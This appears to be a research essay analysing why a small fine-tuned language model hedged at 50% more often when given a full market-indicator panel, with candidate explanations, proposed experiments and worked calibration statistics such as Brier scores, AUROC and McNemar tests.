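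Whether caution is justified depends partly on timing. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market long before an event, when much could still change. Shortly before the outcome, market prices reflected news sooner than the models' forecasts did and became more accurate. A forecaster with older news has good reason to be less certain, but these models also had the market price, so their forecasts in the last hours would have been better if they had been closer to it.

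Slight underconfidence about a likely event also does little harm to a model's Brier score. If an event has a 99% chance and the model assigns it 90%, its expected score is worse by (0.90 − 0.99)², or 0.0081. If the prompt already shows that the answer is yes and the model assigns it 50%, the penalty is 0.25, about 31 times as much.

The reasons for doubt are different too. An event with a 99% chance may still fail to happen, whatever the forecaster reads today. When a prompt contains both prices, the only doubt is whether the model has read and compared them correctly. A long panel could lead to more mistakes, which would justify a somewhat lower probability. But a model that misreads one panel in twenty should still assign 95% to the answer it finds. A probability of 50% would be appropriate only if the model compared two numbers no better than chance.

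## Reasoning, anchoring or training: what could explain the shift

Aggarwal's small model moved towards 50% from both sides when it was given the full panel instead of two prices. It hedged on 16 of the 40 questions instead of 4. Its hedges rose from four to nine on the 11 questions whose answer was yes, and from none to seven on the 29 whose answer was no. All its other answers were on the correct side of 50%.

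Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a rise of that size. When Aggarwal rescored the same trained model, individual results changed by one or two cases out of 24. But he observed the rise in only one trained model and did not test what caused it.

A full explanation has to cover both why more data made the model less willing to take a side and why it then wrote exactly 50% instead of, say, 80%. Most of the eight candidate explanations cover only one of these. Parts of two come from Aggarwal, and the rest are inferences, some of them from experiments on how irrelevant numbers, wording and criticism affect other models.

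### Slot machines, hearsay and criticism

Anchoring occurs when a number shifts a judgement without good reason. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) put 50 factual questions, such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In some prompts, a sentence before the question mentioned a slot machine that had stopped on 64, and in others on 79. They calculated the token probability of nine possible answers to each question, with and without the slot machine sentence.

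They measured the shift by adding up the changes in the nine probabilities, ignoring signs, and halving the total. If one answer falls from 50% to 40%, another rises from 20% to 30% and the others stay the same, the shift is 0.1. Models that had been more certain of their top answer shifted less. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty went with a shift about 0.04 smaller. Accuracy made no clear difference, so the slot machine shifted a confidently wrong model about as much as a confidently right one. High numbers had more influence than low ones.

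Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. A one-unit change in log-odds moves a probability of 50% by 23 points but one of 95% by at most 8. So confident answers would shift less even if the slot machine changed the log-odds of every answer by the same amount. Still, the link was steepest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger relative of the 3-billion-parameter model that Aggarwal fine-tuned.

Wording and answer format can also change the probability a model states. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene, a statement about it, and one more sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 set-ups, the stated probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. When the new sentence began "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something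 else you learned", the shift was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the 15. In the three original set-ups, the hearsay wording also made more answers move the wrong way, so the models were not simply discounting a weaker source.

The answer format had a larger effect on small models. When Jhang asked Qwen3-8B for five weighted estimates instead of one number, the share of answers at or beyond 5% or 95% fell from 29.6% to 4.3%. The average movement fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points, compared with a fall from 25.3 to 22.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing the answer format can therefore move a small model's probabilities towards the middle even when the evidence stays the same. Aggarwal used the same format for both amounts of data, so the format cannot by itself have caused the rise in hedging, though it may have made the model's probabilities easier to shift.

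Criticism is the third influence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was the latitude of a city. They then gave it an answer from a fictitious second model and told it how often that model was right. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% when the prompt hid it.

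Gemma tended to stick to an answer it could see, but it overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 75% sure of an answer, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should drop to about 56%. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required, which would take it to about 27% in this example. Supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far as required.

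Advice affected Gemma's answers even when the source was right only half the time, which provides no information when there are two options. When such a source disagreed, Gemma switched its answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%. Some of those switches were random because the researchers sampled Gemma's answers. They also took its confidence from token probabilities, as Owusu and Feldman did, so neither experiment shows directly what happens to a stated probability.

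### A number written before the reasoning

In his prompt, Aggarwal asked for a decision, then the probability of yes, then one sentence of reasoning. A language model writes from left to right, so a sentence that comes after the probability cannot have informed it. The one hedged reply that he quotes follows this order, giving a probability of 50 and then a sentence stating that the price has risen and the answer is yes.

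Aggarwal argues that his trained models work well when the format leaves room for reasoning. He thinks this prompt does, because every reply to it contained a reasoning sentence. But that sentence could help only with the text that came after it. His raw outputs would show whether all 16 hedged replies kept the requested order and whether their reasoning was correct.

Fine-tuning may have made the order matter more. In the training examples, the model reasoned before it answered, but this prompt required a number without that reasoning first. In the coin experiments, several models gave much better probabilities after writing out the counts.

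Other tests of the trained model suggest that reasoning first would help. When prompted to reason before answering, it was right on 95.8% of answerable questions about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather, and its average stated confidence was about 90%. Its training targets were 90 for yes and 10 for no, so with an average near 90%, few of its answers can have been 50%. All of these questions came with a data panel, but the panels were shorter than those in the 40-question test, and most questions involved a different kind of comparison.

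Answer order cannot explain why hedging increased, because the order was the same with two prices and with the full panel. A lack of reasoning doesn't always lead to hedging either. Aggarwal also tested a format with no reasoning, in which several versions of the trained model were right 57.2% of the time with an average confidence of 84.0%. If no answer had a confidence above 90%, at most 15% of them can have been at exactly 50%, compared with 40% in the full-panel test.

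Those results also show that answering 50% was unjustified after reasoning, when the model could read a panel and was nearly always right. Before reasoning, it may have done little better than chance on some questions, and 50% would then have been close to the right level of confidence. A longer panel could make the right prices harder to find without reasoning, which would also explain the rise in hedging.

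Two facts count against this. In the full panel that Aggarwal prints, "down 9.1%" appears next to the older price, so a model would not need to subtract. And the versions given no chance to reason were often wrong without lowering their confidence to match, which makes it doubtful that this kind of model hedges when it should.

A simple test of whether the hedging was justified is to give the model the 16 questions it hedged on, with the same panels, and have it choose yes or no without any reasoning. If it gets about eight right, the number expected from guessing, its 50% estimates were justified. A score of 15 or 16 would mean the model could already pick the right answer when it wrote 50%.

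Reasoning first does not always push probabilities away from 50%, though. In a small test, Jhang had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini write two to four sentences before giving a probability. Extreme answers became rarer (from 13.3% to 8.7% and from 18.0% to 10.7%), even though the models got better at telling helpful sentences from unhelpful ones. Less extreme probabilities may have been an improvement there, because the questions had no certain answer, but they would not be an improvement on a question whose answer is determined by two prices.

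### A pull from the panel's numbers

Anchoring can explain the shift only if there was a number that could have pulled the answer toward it. The most likely one in the panel is the relative strength index (RSI), which compares recent gains with recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100. It looks like a percentage and is often in the middle of the scale. The model also seems to have been less sure of its yes answers, since four were already at 50% when it was given two prices. Owusu and Feldman found that less certain models shift more.

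But anchoring should spread the answers out. The Bitcoin panel has an RSI of 31.5, which would pull an answer towards 30%. After a ten-day rise the RSI is usually above 50, so it might pull a yes answer from 90% down to 60% or 70%. With the full panel, only two of the 11 yes answers were 60% or 70%, and the other nine were exactly 50%.

Owusu and Feldman's test was also more likely to produce anchoring than a market panel is. The slot machine's number was close to the plausible answers and in the same form, whereas most numbers in a market panel are prices in the thousands or ratios such as 0.70. Anchoring is therefore one of the weaker explanations, and it is an inference, since Aggarwal does not suggest it.

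### Ninety, ten and "fifty-fifty"

The training targets could explain why the answers jumped instead of moving gradually. Aggarwal argues that training only on targets of 90 and 10 destroyed the model's ability to express graded uncertainty. He makes this argument about the overconfident answers in the no-reasoning format, so applying it to the hedges is an inference.

The model always wrote the most likely token instead of sampling at random, which may have exaggerated the jumps in its stated probability. Suppose that with two prices, the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 45% and the digit 5 a probability of 40%, so it writes 90. If the panel changes those figures to 42% and 43%, it writes 50. The stated probability falls by 40 points, although each token's probability changed by only three.

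But targets of 90 and 10 alone should produce more answers of 90 and 10. None of the targets was 50, and the model also wrote 60, 70 and 80, so it could still give values in between. The targets were also the same whatever the prompt contained, so they cannot explain why the panel affected the answers. At most, training on these targets gave the model little practice at choosing a number when it was only fairly sure.

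If so, the model may have fallen back on the common phrase "fifty-fifty". Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys in which people estimated the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Suspiciously many people answered 50%, but the excess disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with explicit options. They concluded that an open question leads some people to write 50 for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea.

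Later work supports this reading. De Bruin (2000) says in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* that people may write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty chance" without intending the number. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) likewise treat the extra 50s as signs of ignorance and say that decision analysts should not read them as true probabilities of 50%.

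A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it could have acquired the same habit. Aggarwal also treats the model's 50 as expressing no view, but he offers no evidence about what produced it. The reasoning sentence makes that reading less certain, because the model named the right answer a few words after the number. It may have had no view when it wrote the number, or it may have had one and reported it poorly.

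In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, and then whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. A researcher could ask the small model the same follow-up question after each answer. If it chose "don't know" much more often after 50% than after 60%, that would support the "no view" explanation. Models are not always accurate about their own answers, so a useful second check would be to offer a list of probabilities to choose from, as Fischhoff and De Bruin did.

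This explanation accounts for the 50s better than any other, but it leaves open why the panel made them more common.

### Irrelevant and opposing indicators

The extra indicators may have weakened the effect of the two prices. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. In experiments by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), people made less extreme predictions about a person when they were given irrelevant details along with relevant ones.

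Averaging would produce this effect. If the prices alone suggest 90% and each of six useless indicators suggests 50%, the average is (90 + 6 × 50) / 7, or about 56%. Under Bayes' rule, the six useless indicators would leave the answer at 90%.

Irrelevant text makes models less accurate. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models prompts of up to 128,000 tokens in which only one passage contained the answer. The rest was filler, such as "The grass is green", or on-topic passages that did not contain the answer. As on-topic passages replaced the filler, most of the loss in accuracy often came early. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of questions, replacing the first tenth of the filler accounted for 58% of the total loss.

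Gao and colleagues explain this by the way models distribute attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the next token. The shares of attention add up to 100%, so other passages can take attention away from the one that matters. For example:

- The passage with the answer has a weight of 1, and each of 100 filler passages has a weight of 0.001. The right passage gets 1/1.1 of the attention, or about 91%.
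- Ten of the fillers become on-topic passages with a weight of 0.4 each. The share falls to 1/5.09, or about 20%.
- All 100 become on-topic passages. The share falls to 1/41, or about 2%.

Market indicators are on topic for a question about a price, so they could distract the model from the two prices in this way. But the panel was only a few lines long, and distraction in these experiments led to wrong answers, whereas the small model never chose the wrong side. The earlier experiments on confidence are also mixed, since irrelevant passages often lowered it but inconclusive results had little effect.

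Dilution also doesn't explain why the model, given the full panel, hedged on 82% of the yes questions and 24% of the no questions. If hedging were unrelated to the answer, a gap this large in this direction would occur about once in 700 times.

Misleading indicators might explain the shift. Of the 40 prices, 29 had fallen over the ten days, which suggests a mostly falling market. In such a market, a price can rise over ten days and still be below its 50-day average, and the panel may carry a label such as BEAR_VOLATILE. The indicators would then contradict a yes more often than a no.

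Kumaran and colleagues' results make this more plausible, since Gemma overreacted to opposing advice but not much to supporting advice. Models may also ignore how strong the evidence is. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* describes a card game in which Llama-3.1-70B changed its beliefs by almost the same amount however strong the evidence was. The correlation between those updates and the correct ones was only about 0.06.

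Opposing indicators cannot fully explain the shift, however. The model hedged on four yes questions even without indicators, so its yes answers were less secure from the start. Anything that made the model hedge more might therefore have affected those answers most. The opposing-indicator explanation also requires that the indicators pointed upwards on many of the seven no questions the model hedged on. Anyone with the panels can check this without running a model, by counting how often the indicators disagreed with the price change on hedged and unhedged questions.

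### A learned link between panels and declining

Fine-tuning may have taught the model to be cautious whenever it saw a panel of indicators. The model was meant to decline the unknowable training cases, and half of them came with a panel that did not help. Some of that caution could have affected the number it gave even when it decided to answer.

Aggarwal tried to prevent this by pairing the unhelpful panels with similar ones that did settle the question, so that the presence of a panel did not reveal the right decision. This seems to have worked for the decision, because the model answered all 40 questions. A leftover tendency to decline would also be more likely to produce "NA", which the model was told to give instead of a probability when it declined.

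The layout of the panels may have contributed to the shift. Aggarwal rewrote half of the unhelpful panels from a single line into several, to resemble a professional dashboard. His description of this step mentions only the unhelpful panels. If the helpful ones stayed on one line, "decline" was the correct response to every multi-line panel in training, and the full market panel also has several lines. The training data would show whether any helpful panels had several lines.

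The twelve large models give this explanation some indirect support, because they had no such training and were almost always right on answerable questions with panels. But they are also far more capable than a model with 3 billion parameters, so size could explain the difference equally well. Running the same 40 questions on the small model as it was before fine-tuning would help distinguish between the two explanations. If it hedged just as much with the full panel, the training examples could not be responsible.

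### How the explanations compare

The table shows which parts of the result each explanation would account for by itself.

| Explanation | Where it comes from | More hedging with the panel | Exactly 50% | More hedging on yes questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified doubt | Inference | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Pull from the panel's numbers | Inference | Possibly | Rarely | No |
| Targets of 90 and 10 | Aggarwal, about another result | No | Partly | No |
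| 50 as "no view" | Aggarwal, and research on people | No | Yes | No |
| Dilution | Inference | Yes | Partly | No |
| Link between panels and declining | Inference | Yes | Partly | No |
| Opposing indicators | Inference | Yes | Partly | Possibly |
| Answer order | Inference | No | No | No |

Answer order explains none of the three, but it has the firmest basis because the prompt specifies the order. It is also the simplest explanation of how the model could give a useless number and then a correct reason. Most plausibly, then, the model had to give a number before it had worked out the answer, something in the panel made it less sure, and it wrote 50 because it had no clear view.

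The cause of the shift remains uncertain. Anchoring on the panel's numbers fits worst, because it should have produced more varied answers. Opposing indicators fit slightly better than dilution or a learned link with declining, because they would also explain the imbalance between yes and no. But that comparison depends on 11 yes questions and a guess about what their panels contained. Justified doubt could explain much of the shift or none of it, depending on how well the model does when it has to choose.

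### Tests that would tell them apart

The easiest test is to repeat the experiment on existing models. Aggarwal trained five more versions with the same recipe and different random seeds, but did not test them on these 40 questions. If most of them do not hedge more when given the full panel, the cause is probably an accident of one training run, and none of the eight explanations is needed. New tests should also use more questions. Researchers can use past prices to write hundreds with known answers, half of which should be "yes".

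The next step is to have the prompt ask for the reasoning first and the probability last, with everything else unchanged. If the extra hedges disappear, the model needed to write out the comparison before giving a number. If they remain, answer order and doubt before reasoning are both unlikely explanations, and the model has trouble turning a known answer into a probability. Neither result would show what about the panel mattered.

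To find that out, researchers could replace the extra indicators with other text of the same length while keeping the two prices:

1. An unrelated passage, such as part of a recipe, would test whether length alone causes hedging.
2. A description of the company or currency, without numbers, would test dilution by on-topic material.
3. The original indicators, printed on one line instead of several, would test whether the model had linked the layout with declining.

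Changing the panel's numbers takes more care, because a high RSI is both a large number and a sign of rising prices. Suppose we set the RSI to 20 or 80 to see whether the answer follows it. If the price fell and the RSI is 80, anchoring on the number would raise the answer from 10%, but so would treating the RSI as evidence that the price rose, so this test could not separate the two explanations.

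A better design would make two changes. The first would add a number with no meaning for markets, such as the result from Owusu and Feldman's slot machine, and set it to 20 or 80. Only anchoring predicts that the answer will follow this number. The second would remove the slot machine and make the indicators either all agree or all disagree with the price change. If the model hedges mostly when they disagree, opposing indicators are the better explanation. If it hedges equally often in both cases, dilution or the learned link is more likely.

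Asking the model for the probability of no instead of yes would help explain the imbalance. When the price has risen, the right answer would then be a low number instead of a high one. If the model still hedges mostly on rising prices, the cause is probably the panels or how the model compares the prices. If it now hedges mostly on falling prices, it has trouble writing high probabilities. Comparing the two versions can also show whether the model's answers are inconsistent, since the probabilities of yes and no should add up to 100%.

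Retraining with graded targets would test the effect of the 90 and 10 targets. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* already uses continuous targets. Its method estimates a model's confidence from its internal activity, then fine-tunes the model to state that estimate. A simpler version for the small model would base each target on how often the model gets that type of question right.

If a model trained in this way answers 90% with two prices and 80% with the full panel, the panel still makes it less sure, but the narrow targets had turned a small loss of confidence into a drop to 50%. If it still answers 50% with the full panel, the targets were not the main problem. The retraining should use several random seeds for each set of targets, because Aggarwal's trained models varied considerably between seeds in how well they separated answerable from unknowable questions.

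## How to measure whether stated probabilities stay informative

A model can hedge much more often while its probabilities keep most of their information. Aggarwal's small model answered exactly 50% four times as often with the full panel as with two prices, yet its AUROC fell only from 1.00 to about 0.90. An experiment should therefore measure hedging and loss of information separately, and use far more than the 40 questions and one model behind this result.

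### Four versions of each question

Suppose the question is whether a share price rose over the past ten days, and the prompt always shows today's price. An experimenter can vary whether the prompt also shows the price ten days ago, which settles the answer, and whether it contains placebo text, such as the address of the company's head office.

| Version | Old price | Placebo text | Ideal probability |
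|---|---|---|---|
| Short, unsettled | Missing | No | About 50% |
| Long, unsettled | Missing | Yes | About 50% |
| Short, settled | Shown | No | Near 0% or 100% |
| Long, settled | Shown | Yes | Near 0% or 100% |

The old price is diagnostic evidence, so adding it should change the model's probability a lot. Adding the placebo tests the effect of length and should leave the probability unchanged. Zhang and colleagues required confidence to be calibrated at every stage of a game and to rise as useful clues arrived. Here, the requirement that confidence rise applies only to the old price.

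Market indicators need their own version because they are clues when the old price is missing, but not when the prompt shows both prices.

The experiment then has six steps:

1. Write questions whose answers you can check, half of them yes and half no. Balance them within each date too, so that a model cannot do well by noticing that the whole market fell.
2. Give the model every version of every question, each in a new conversation, with the same instructions and answer format.
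3. Ask for each answer about ten times, with random sampling switched on.
4. Keep every reply, including refusals and unreadable ones, and plot the stated probabilities separately for yes and no questions.
5. For each version, calculate the share of answers at exactly 50%, the calibration gap, the AUROC and the Brier score.
6. Compare each question's answers in one version with its own answers in another.

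Balance between yes and no answers matters. The answer was no for 29 of the 40 questions in Aggarwal's set, so a program that always said no would have been right 72.5% of the time. Igoe and colleagues balanced their hypotheses and also excluded those whose answers were nearly always the same, which a model could get right without reading the evidence.

### Repeated answers and the whole distribution

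One reply per prompt gives a noisy measurement. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system built from language models, reports that scores based on a single forecast per question varied a lot even when averaged over 1,610 questions. It reports little further gain beyond a handful of forecasts per question, and uses ten. Li and colleagues also took ten answers per prompt in their study of medical and Wikipedia questions, and calculated that sampling noise added less than 0.01 to their Brier scores.

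Repeated answers should be scored separately, before any averaging. Suppose the correct answer to a question is yes, and a model gives yes a probability of 90% the first time and 10% the second. The average is 50%, although the model never hedged. Scoring each answer first gives a mean Brier score of (0.01 + 0.81) / 2, or 0.41, but scoring the average gives 0.25. In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten forecasts before scoring improved the result from 0.1182 to 0.1140. That is a good reason to average when forecasting, but the score of an averaged forecast doesn't describe the single reply that a user sees.

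Averaging over questions hides even more. On a set where half the events happen, a model that assigns 90% to every event that happens and 10% to every event that doesn't has a mean forecast of 50%, the same as a model that always assigns 50%. Aggarwal's twelve large models had a mean of 49.1% on their full-panel forecasts, and the events happened 50.6% of the time. Comparing only those two averages would not reveal that the forecasts tended to be higher for events that did not happen.

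A histogram of the stated probabilities can show shifts that a mean obscures. Igoe and colleagues plotted all 13,056 answers from each model and found that models that wrote their probabilities as text used fewer than 100 different values. With so few values in use, a change in the evidence can move many answers from one common value to another, which a mean would show as a small change.

### Scoring the small model

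Aggarwal lists the probabilities the small model gave on the 11 yes questions. With two prices it answered 50% four times, 60% twice, 80% once and 90% four times. With the full panel it answered 50% nine times, 60% once and 70% once. On the 29 no questions, every answer was below 50% with two prices, and seven rose to 50% with the full panel. The scores in this section are calculations from those counts.

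The Brier scores on the yes questions are:

- two prices: (4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.01) / 11 = 1.40 / 11 = 0.127
- full panel: (9 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.09) / 11 = 2.50 / 11 = 0.227

The second score is close to the 0.250 that the model would have got by answering 50% every time.

AUROC needs both kinds of question. Pairing each of the 11 yes questions with each of the 29 no questions gives 319 pairs. With two prices, the lowest yes answer was 50% and every no answer was below that, so all 319 pairs were in the right order. With the full panel:

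- The two yes answers above 50% beat all 29 no answers, which makes 58 correct pairs.
- The nine yes answers at 50% beat the 22 no answers below 50%, which makes 198.
- The same nine tie with the seven no answers at 50%. Those 63 ties count as half, which makes 31.5.

The total is 287.5 out of 319, or 0.90.

| | Two prices | Full panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of exactly 50%, yes questions | 4 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
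| Answers of exactly 50%, all questions | 4 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Brier score, yes questions | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| AUROC, all questions | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy if only answers above 50% mean yes | 90% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy of always saying no | 72.5% | 72.5% |

With the full panel, the model's accuracy is only five points higher than that of a program that always says no, but its AUROC is fairly good. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the accuracy rule counts every 50% as a no. Nine yes questions are therefore scored as wrong, whereas the AUROC reflects that the model gave those nine higher probabilities than 22 of the no questions.

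### What each measure misses

The share of answers at exactly 50% is the most direct measure of hedging, but it misses a fall from 90% to 60%, and it would drop to zero if the model switched from 50% to 51%. Also reporting the share between 40% and 60% would catch both changes. Neither share shows whether the hedging was justified. The unsettled versions help with this because 50% is the right answer to them until the old price is included.

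A model's calibration can improve while its answers become less informative. When the small model was given two prices, it answered 50% on four questions, and the correct answer to all four was yes, so the stated probability was 50 points below the actual frequency. When it was given the full panel, it answered 50% on sixteen questions, and the correct answer to nine of them (56%) was yes, which reduced the gap to six points. The gap shrank because the model was now answering 50% on yes and no questions alike.

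AUROC has the opposite weakness because it measures only how the probabilities are ranked. A model that gave 51% to every question whose answer is yes and 49% to every question whose answer is no would score a perfect 1.00. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for this reason, since stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. But changes in scale are part of what a study of hedging needs to detect.

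An AUROC above 0.5 can also depend on very few answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested small models that stated the same top confidence almost every time. Their AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, because 3–13% of replies stated a different confidence. The other replies all stated the same confidence, so it would not help a user tell which of them were right.

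When many answers are the same, AUROC also depends on how ties are scored, so two studies could report different values for identical answers. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives a tied pair no credit instead of half credit. With that formula, the small model's full-panel AUROC would be 256 / 319, or 0.80, and a model that always said 50% would score zero.

The Brier score reflects errors of both scale and order but does not separate them. CORP does, by splitting the score into parts. After the best possible recalibration, the small model's Brier score over all 40 questions would be zero with two prices and 0.098 with the full panel. Always stating the overall frequency of yes, 27.5%, would score 0.199. Discrimination, the improvement over that baseline, therefore falls from 0.199 to 0.101, a loss of about half. AUROC shows a smaller loss, keeping four-fifths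 of its margin above the 0.5 of random guessing, because it gives full credit for ranking a hedged yes above a confident no. CORP also takes into account how little a 50% answer reveals about its question. With only 40 answers, CORP probably overstates the remaining discrimination slightly.

None of these scores tracks individual questions, but Li and colleagues offer two measures that do. The first, change correlation, would miss a drift in confidence common to all questions. The second is the average absolute difference between the change in confidence and the change in the success rate. If confidence falls 20 points and the success rate stays the same, the difference is 20 points.

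This second measure can give too high a score to a model whose confidence hardly changes. For Kimi K2.6 on one set of medical cases, the success rate changed by at most 10 points in about three-quarters of the comparisons. Its stated confidence scored slightly better there than the confidence from the training method SuffiCE, partly because it changed about half as much. But the second measure works well when the added material is a placebo and the question is already settled, because the model's confidence should not change in that case.

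### A paired test for hedging

The small model answered the same questions with both amounts of data, so a statistical test should compare each question with itself. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer was exactly 50%. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version of the test to compare two models on the same words. Applied to hedging, it works as follows:

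1. Count the questions that the model hedged on only with the full panel, and those it hedged on only with two prices. Ignore the questions where it hedged both times or neither time.
2. If the panel had no effect on hedging, each question that changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a fair coin toss.
3. The p-value is the probability that such tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real changes did, in either direction.

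Aggarwal's paper gives the total number of hedges with two prices and with the full panel, but not which questions were hedged. Hedges on the yes questions rose from four to nine, and only two yes questions were not hedged with the full panel. So zero, one or two yes questions stopped being hedged, and five, six or seven, respectively, became hedged. None of the no questions was hedged with two prices, so all seven hedges with the full panel were new.

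| Yes questions: newly hedged / no longer hedged | p-value, yes questions | All questions: newly hedged / no longer hedged | p-value, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0 | 0.06 | 12 / 0 | 0.0005 |
| 6 / 1 | 0.13 | 13 / 1 | 0.002 |
| 7 / 2 | 0.18 | 14 / 2 | 0.004 |

For the first row, the probability that five tosses all land on a chosen side is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. Counting both directions doubles that to 1/16, or 0.0625. Twelve tosses give 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005. For the second row, the probability of at least six heads in seven tosses is (7 + 1) / 128, and doubling it gives 0.125.

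The yes questions alone therefore don't provide strong evidence, however they pair up. If only five of them changed, the p-value could not have been below 0.06 even if all five changed in the same direction. The no questions alone have a p-value of 0.016, and the rise looks clearly larger than chance only when they are included. The raw outputs that Aggarwal released would show which row is correct.

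There are two reasons to trust these p-values less than usual. First, the test assumes that the questions are independent, but prices in one market tend to move together, and so do their indicators. If the 40 questions carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the extreme splits would be equivalent to about 6 / 0 and 7 / 1, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.07. Second, the tests came after the result, and testing for a surprising pattern in the same data where it was noticed produces small p-values too often.

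The exact test is worth the slight extra effort because the usual approximation would give a p-value of 0.025 instead of 0.06 for a 5 / 0 split. The choice can matter even in a large sample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two models on 10,042 questions and got a p-value of 0.049 from the approximation and 0.054 from the exact test.

With ten answers to each prompt, hedging on each question is a rate instead of a yes or no. The change in Brier score is also a number, and a paired bootstrap can handle both. The experimenter draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers to each question together, then recalculates the average change. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives an interval for the change. If several questions share a date, the experimenter should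 draw whole dates instead of single questions.

### Recalibration and tied answers

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with another according to a fixed rule. It can undo a change of scale, so it could recover part of what the small model lost. For example, counting 50% as a yes would raise accuracy with two prices from 90% to 100%, because the answer to all four hedged questions was yes. With the full panel, accuracy would rise only from 77.5% to 82.5%, because the rule would correct nine questions whose answer was yes but make seven whose answer was no wrong.

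A rule of this kind has to give all sixteen hedged answers the same probability. The best choice is 56%, the share with the answer yes, and it improves their average Brier score only from 0.250 to 0.246. The AUROC can't rise. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives a general formula for AUROC in which every tied pair contributes one half, whatever score the pair shares.

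Platt scaling is a popular method for adjusting probabilities. Its simplest form converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies by a constant and converts back. This leaves 50% unchanged because its log-odds are zero. With a multiplier of √3 (about 1.73), 60% becomes 67% and 70% becomes 81%, but the small model's Brier score on the yes questions with the full panel would improve only from 0.227 to 0.218. A fuller version also adds a constant to the log-odds, which does move 50%, but it moves all sixteen hedged answers together.

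The same multiplier has had mixed results on real forecasts. It improved the Brier score in *AIA Forecaster* from 0.1140 to 0.1076, mostly through forecasts between 60% and 80% or between 20% and 40%. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) it made the score slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Moving forecasts away from 50% helps only if enough of them are on the correct side, because it makes the wrong ones worse.

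A recalibration rule may also fail when the amount of evidence changes. With two prices, the small model gave a probability of 50% on four questions, and the answer to all four was yes. A rule fitted to those answers would turn every 50% into 100%. On the full panel, this would raise the hedged answers' contribution to the Brier score over all 40 questions from 0.100 to 0.175, because seven of the questions with hedged answers had the answer no. Four answers are far too few to fit a rule, but the risk exists in larger samples too. The experimenter should fit the rule on one set of questions and test it on another, separately for each version of the prompt.

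Better-tested examples also show that rescaling a model's confidence can improve calibration without better separating right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues applied Platt scaling to Qwen3.5-9B's token-based confidence on medical exam cases, which halved the Brier score from 0.268 to 0.134 but left the AUROC at 0.746. Only training the model changed how its answers ranked by confidence, raising the AUROC to 0.815. Igoe and colleagues also found that rescaling fixed most of the miscalibration in their models without improving discrimination. They point out that rescaling requires known answers, which a user asking a new question does not have.

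Separating answers that have the same stated probability requires information that the stated numbers don't contain. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* uses the token probabilities of the digits. Suppose a model states 50% for two answers, and the digit 5 had a probability of 43% both times. For the first answer, the digit 9 had a probability of 42% and the digit 1 had 15%. For the second, 9 had 15% and 1 had 42%. Averaging 50%, 90% and 10%, weighted by these probabilities, gives about 61% for the first answer and 39% for the second.

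When the researchers used such averages for Qwen3-32B, the number of different confidence values per dataset rose from at most 12 to at least 630. The AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong answers rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the added detail was not very informative. The method might help more with the small model, and Aggarwal could test this by recording the digit probabilities. Any improvement would show that the model had more information internally, but users would still see a probability of 50%.

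### Dropping the hedged answers

Leaving out answers of 50% because they favor neither outcome hides the small model's deterioration. The AUROC of the remaining answers was 1.00 both times, and all of the deterioration was in the excluded answers.

Dropping hedges also changes the mix of questions.

| | Two prices | Full panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers left | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Yes questions left | 7 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
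| No questions left | 29 of 29 | 22 of 29 |
| Accuracy of the model | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of always saying no | 80.6% | 91.7% |

With the full panel, a program that ignored the question would be right more than 90% of the time. Because of this problem, Aggarwal reported accuracy without hedges only for the two-price prompts. Comparing only the questions that the model answered both times would not help, because at most two yes questions could qualify, and those are presumably the easiest.

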